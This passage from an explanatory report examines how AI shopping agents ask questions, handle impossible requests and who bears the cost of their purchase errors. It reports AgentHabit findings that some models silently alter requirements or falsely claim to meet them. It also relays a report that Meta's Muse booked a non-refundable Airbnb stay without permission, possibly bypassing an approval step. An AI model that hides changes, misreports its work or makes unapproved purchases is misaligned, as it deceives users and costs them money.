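### How much do more questions help?

In a second experiment with two models, Ning and colleagues required the agent to read the request and the log before it started, list whatever it couldn't settle, and ask Jordan about it.

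| | Sonnet 5, usual method | Sonnet 5, questions first | Qwen3.8-27B, usual method | Qwen3.8-27B, questions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Messages to Jordan per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

For every 100 details that Claude Sonnet 5 needed from Jordan, it originally made 26 useful requests and about 17 unnecessary ones. When it asked questions first, it made 85 useful requests and 115 unnecessary ones.

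Over the 130 tasks, Sonnet 5 sent about 147 more messages and completed 19 more tasks correctly, or nearly eight extra messages for each extra success. Qwen3.8-27B sent about seven. If answering a message costs the principal £1, Sonnet 5's extra questions are worthwhile when getting a task right is worth more than about £8.

Questions could burden real users more or less than this estimate. The simulated Jordan never loses patience, while many people would if an assistant asked things it could have looked up. But several questions sent together may take little longer to answer than one, and the answers probably improved some tasks that still failed on another detail. An agent that asked only the necessary questions would also ask well under half as many.

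Asking at the start also can't deal with obstacles that appear only at checkout. If the agent has used up the principal's patience on early questions, the principal may be slower to answer a later one about a sold-out cake.

### When the request turns out to be impossible

AppWorld-UL, published in July 2026, tests what happens after an agent finds such an obstacle. It has 516 tasks across nine simulated apps, and in 102 of them the only problem is that the agent can't do what the user asked. The agent passes only if it carries out the user's revised request.

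One example that Chen and colleagues wrote to guide the simulated user resembles the birthday errand. The user wants two white T-shirts, but only one is in stock. When the agent reports this, the user ranks the other colours: red, then black, then navy blue. Many of the impossible tasks are less like shopping, such as forwarding an email to an address that doesn't exist.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did best on these tasks, each completing 61.8 per cent. Opus 4.7 asked the necessary question in 81.4 per cent of them, and GPT-5.5 in 80.4 per cent. In tasks where the request was merely ambiguous, Opus 4.7 asked it in 61.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 51.0 per cent. This fits iPrefBench's finding that agents ask more readily when something blocks them.

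Opus 4.7 therefore asked the right question but still failed in about one in five impossible tasks. Chen and colleagues describe a common error in which an agent gets a clear answer and then forgets one of the original requirements. In the birthday errand, the principal might reply "try the supermarket", and the agent then orders a supermarket cake for Sunday. The principal would have answered a question and still have no cake for the party.

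Chen and colleagues also measured how much the user's answers helped by running GPT-5.5 with a user who refused to supply any information. Its success rate fell from 61.8 to 8.8 per cent on the impossible tasks, but only from 38.2 to 24.5 per cent on the ambiguous ones. The difference makes sense because an agent choosing between two notes to attach to an email will often guess correctly, while an agent with a wrong email address has little chance of guessing the right one.

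This is strong evidence that an agent should ask when only the user knows the alternative. It is weaker evidence about closed shops, because Chen and colleagues designed their tasks so that the agent would need the user's answer. If a bakery is closed, an agent can find another one across the road by itself, and many users would accept a cake from there.

When GPT-5.5 had the user's answers from the start, it completed 80.4 per cent of the impossible tasks but still failed about one in five. This gives some support for agreeing on substitutes in advance, since the agent no longer has to recognise the problem and ask a good question.

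The software around a model also affects how well it asks questions. Opus 4.7 scored its 61.8 per cent by writing short programs to operate the apps. When it used its built-in tool calls instead, it completed 25.5 per cent of the impossible tasks and asked the necessary question in only 57.8 per cent. A person choosing a shopping agent therefore can't judge from the model's name alone how well it will ask.

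### Changes that agents don't mention

*AgentHabit* (September 2026) examined what agents disclose. It ran 18 models three times each on 86 open-ended everyday tasks and used a language model to classify their behavior. When information was missing, most of the GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, though the smaller ones did so less. The Qwen and Google models more often filled the gap without asking or saying so.

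The study found a similar pattern when a user's requirements couldn't all be met. An agent might say that the request was impossible, with or without offering an alternative. It might also change the request without saying so, or falsely present its answer as meeting the requirements. GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative, again with exceptions among the smaller ones. Google's models, and to a lesser extent Qwen models, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear.

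An unstated assumption can become expensive later. In one of the study's examples, a person who relies on public transport books accommodation based on an agent's travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumes a car and loses the booking. If the agent had mentioned the car, the person would have lost only a minute.

The tasks were about producing useful answers, so they don't show how often the same models would hide a change when spending someone's money. But the study suggests that an instruction to behave differently may not be enough. When the researchers told two Gemma models to handle missing information in the way they used least, the larger model did so in 11.6 per cent of cases, up from 1.6 per cent, and the smaller one stayed at 1.6 per cent.

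The separate questioning step in iPrefBench had a much larger effect, though it was tested on different models. A developer who wants an agent to disclose substitutions might therefore do better to add a separate check than to rely on an instruction.

### Who pays under a shop's terms

If the agent buys the wrong thing, the shop's terms may leave the customer responsible. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that the American retailer Target changed its terms on 22 March 2026. When a customer authorises Google's Gemini agent to act for them, the agent's purchases are now "considered transactions authorized by you". Customers are responsible for reviewing what the agent does, and Target doesn't guarantee that the agent will act as they intend. According to Realtid, the electronics chain Best Buy also treats an agent's purchases as the customer's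 own.

Terms like Target's seem designed to rule out the argument from agency law that the agent had no authority to buy the item.

A Target spokesperson told Business Insider that customers can return or exchange these purchases under the usual policy, so they aren't stuck with every mistake. If an agent bought a Rose Quartz tumbler from Target by mistake, the customer would lose the time it takes to send it back and wait for another. That is closer to the £5 mistake in the earlier examples than to the £40 one. But the customer has to notice the error while they can still return the item.

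### Protection from payment companies

American Express plans to cover some of these losses. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company had announced protection against mistaken purchases by registered AI agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions, but says the company will offer the protection "in the future".

To use American Express's protection against AI agent errors, the customer will need an eligible US credit card, and the agent must be registered and send American Express a record of the purchase the customer approved. If the agent then buys something that differs from that record, the customer must first try to return it where possible. The protection can then cover the full price and other reasonable charges caused by the error. Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* lists the wrong size, colour and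 merchant among the mistakes an autonomous agent could make.

A principal who approved "a lemon cake from Rosa's" would have a good case if the agent bought the £34 cake across the road. A principal who had also approved that bakery as a fallback would probably have no case, even if the cake contained nuts, because the agent bought what the record allowed. American Express also says that claims may fail when the request uses subjective terms, such as "best" or "really nice". The protection is therefore weakest for vague requests, which give the agent the most room to choose badly.

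Jordan's tumbler falls somewhere in between. Jordan asked for "my insulated tumbler" and never mentioned cream, so a claim would depend on whether the agent wrote the colour into the record before Jordan approved it. Evidence of what the agent ordered could also help, and merchants can choose to share the basket's contents with American Express to make disputes easier to resolve (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

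Realtid also names the payments company Stripe as offering some protection for wrong purchases by AI, but the protection Stripe advertises looks rather different. It includes price protection, no-fee returns, and cover for loss, theft or damage on eligible purchases through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. The Paypers reports that the protection lasts 90 days and applies at select merchants.

A tumbler that arrives intact in the wrong colour isn't lost, stolen or damaged. A free return would make the mistake cheaper, but the customer would still have to arrange it. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service*, the customer, not Stripe, is responsible for purchases made through Stripe's services. So Link seems to reduce the cost of returns, while American Express plans to pay for the agent's error.

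A wrong substitute still does harm under either kind of protection. American Express would take on a loss that used to fall on the customer, and a refund next week doesn't help someone who needed the cake by three. An agent that treated every refundable purchase as harmless would ask too few questions.

### The reported Airbnb booking

Some purchases can't be refunded. The Hungarian news site Infostart reports that Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay for a Meta employee without permission. This is weak evidence, because Infostart was relaying a report by another Hungarian site, Index, about an article on AOL. Infostart doesn't give the price or explain how the booking went through.

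The story also conflicts with descriptions of how Muse works. Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel* says the agent seeks approval before it confirms a purchase. Stripe, whose Link wallet Muse can use, says the customer is asked to approve the total for every purchase in the chat. If the report is accurate, the approval step may have failed, or Muse may have paid in a way that avoided it. The employee could also have approved something without realising it was a final booking.

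A non-refundable booking leaves the customer with the whole loss unless someone else agrees to cover it. Infostart says that protection against unauthorised card charges may not apply when an agent buys something by mistake, because the customer gave it permission to spend. American Express's planned protection might not help either, because it requires a record of what the customer approved, and an agent that books a room the customer didn't approve may have no such record to send.

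Suppose the room costs £300 and a question costs £1. Under the earlier rule, the agent should book without asking only if it is more than 99.7 per cent sure that the principal would accept the room. The threshold for the refundable cake was 80 per cent.

Asking the user to approve only the £34 total is a weak safeguard, because they may not notice that the cake isn't from Rosa's.
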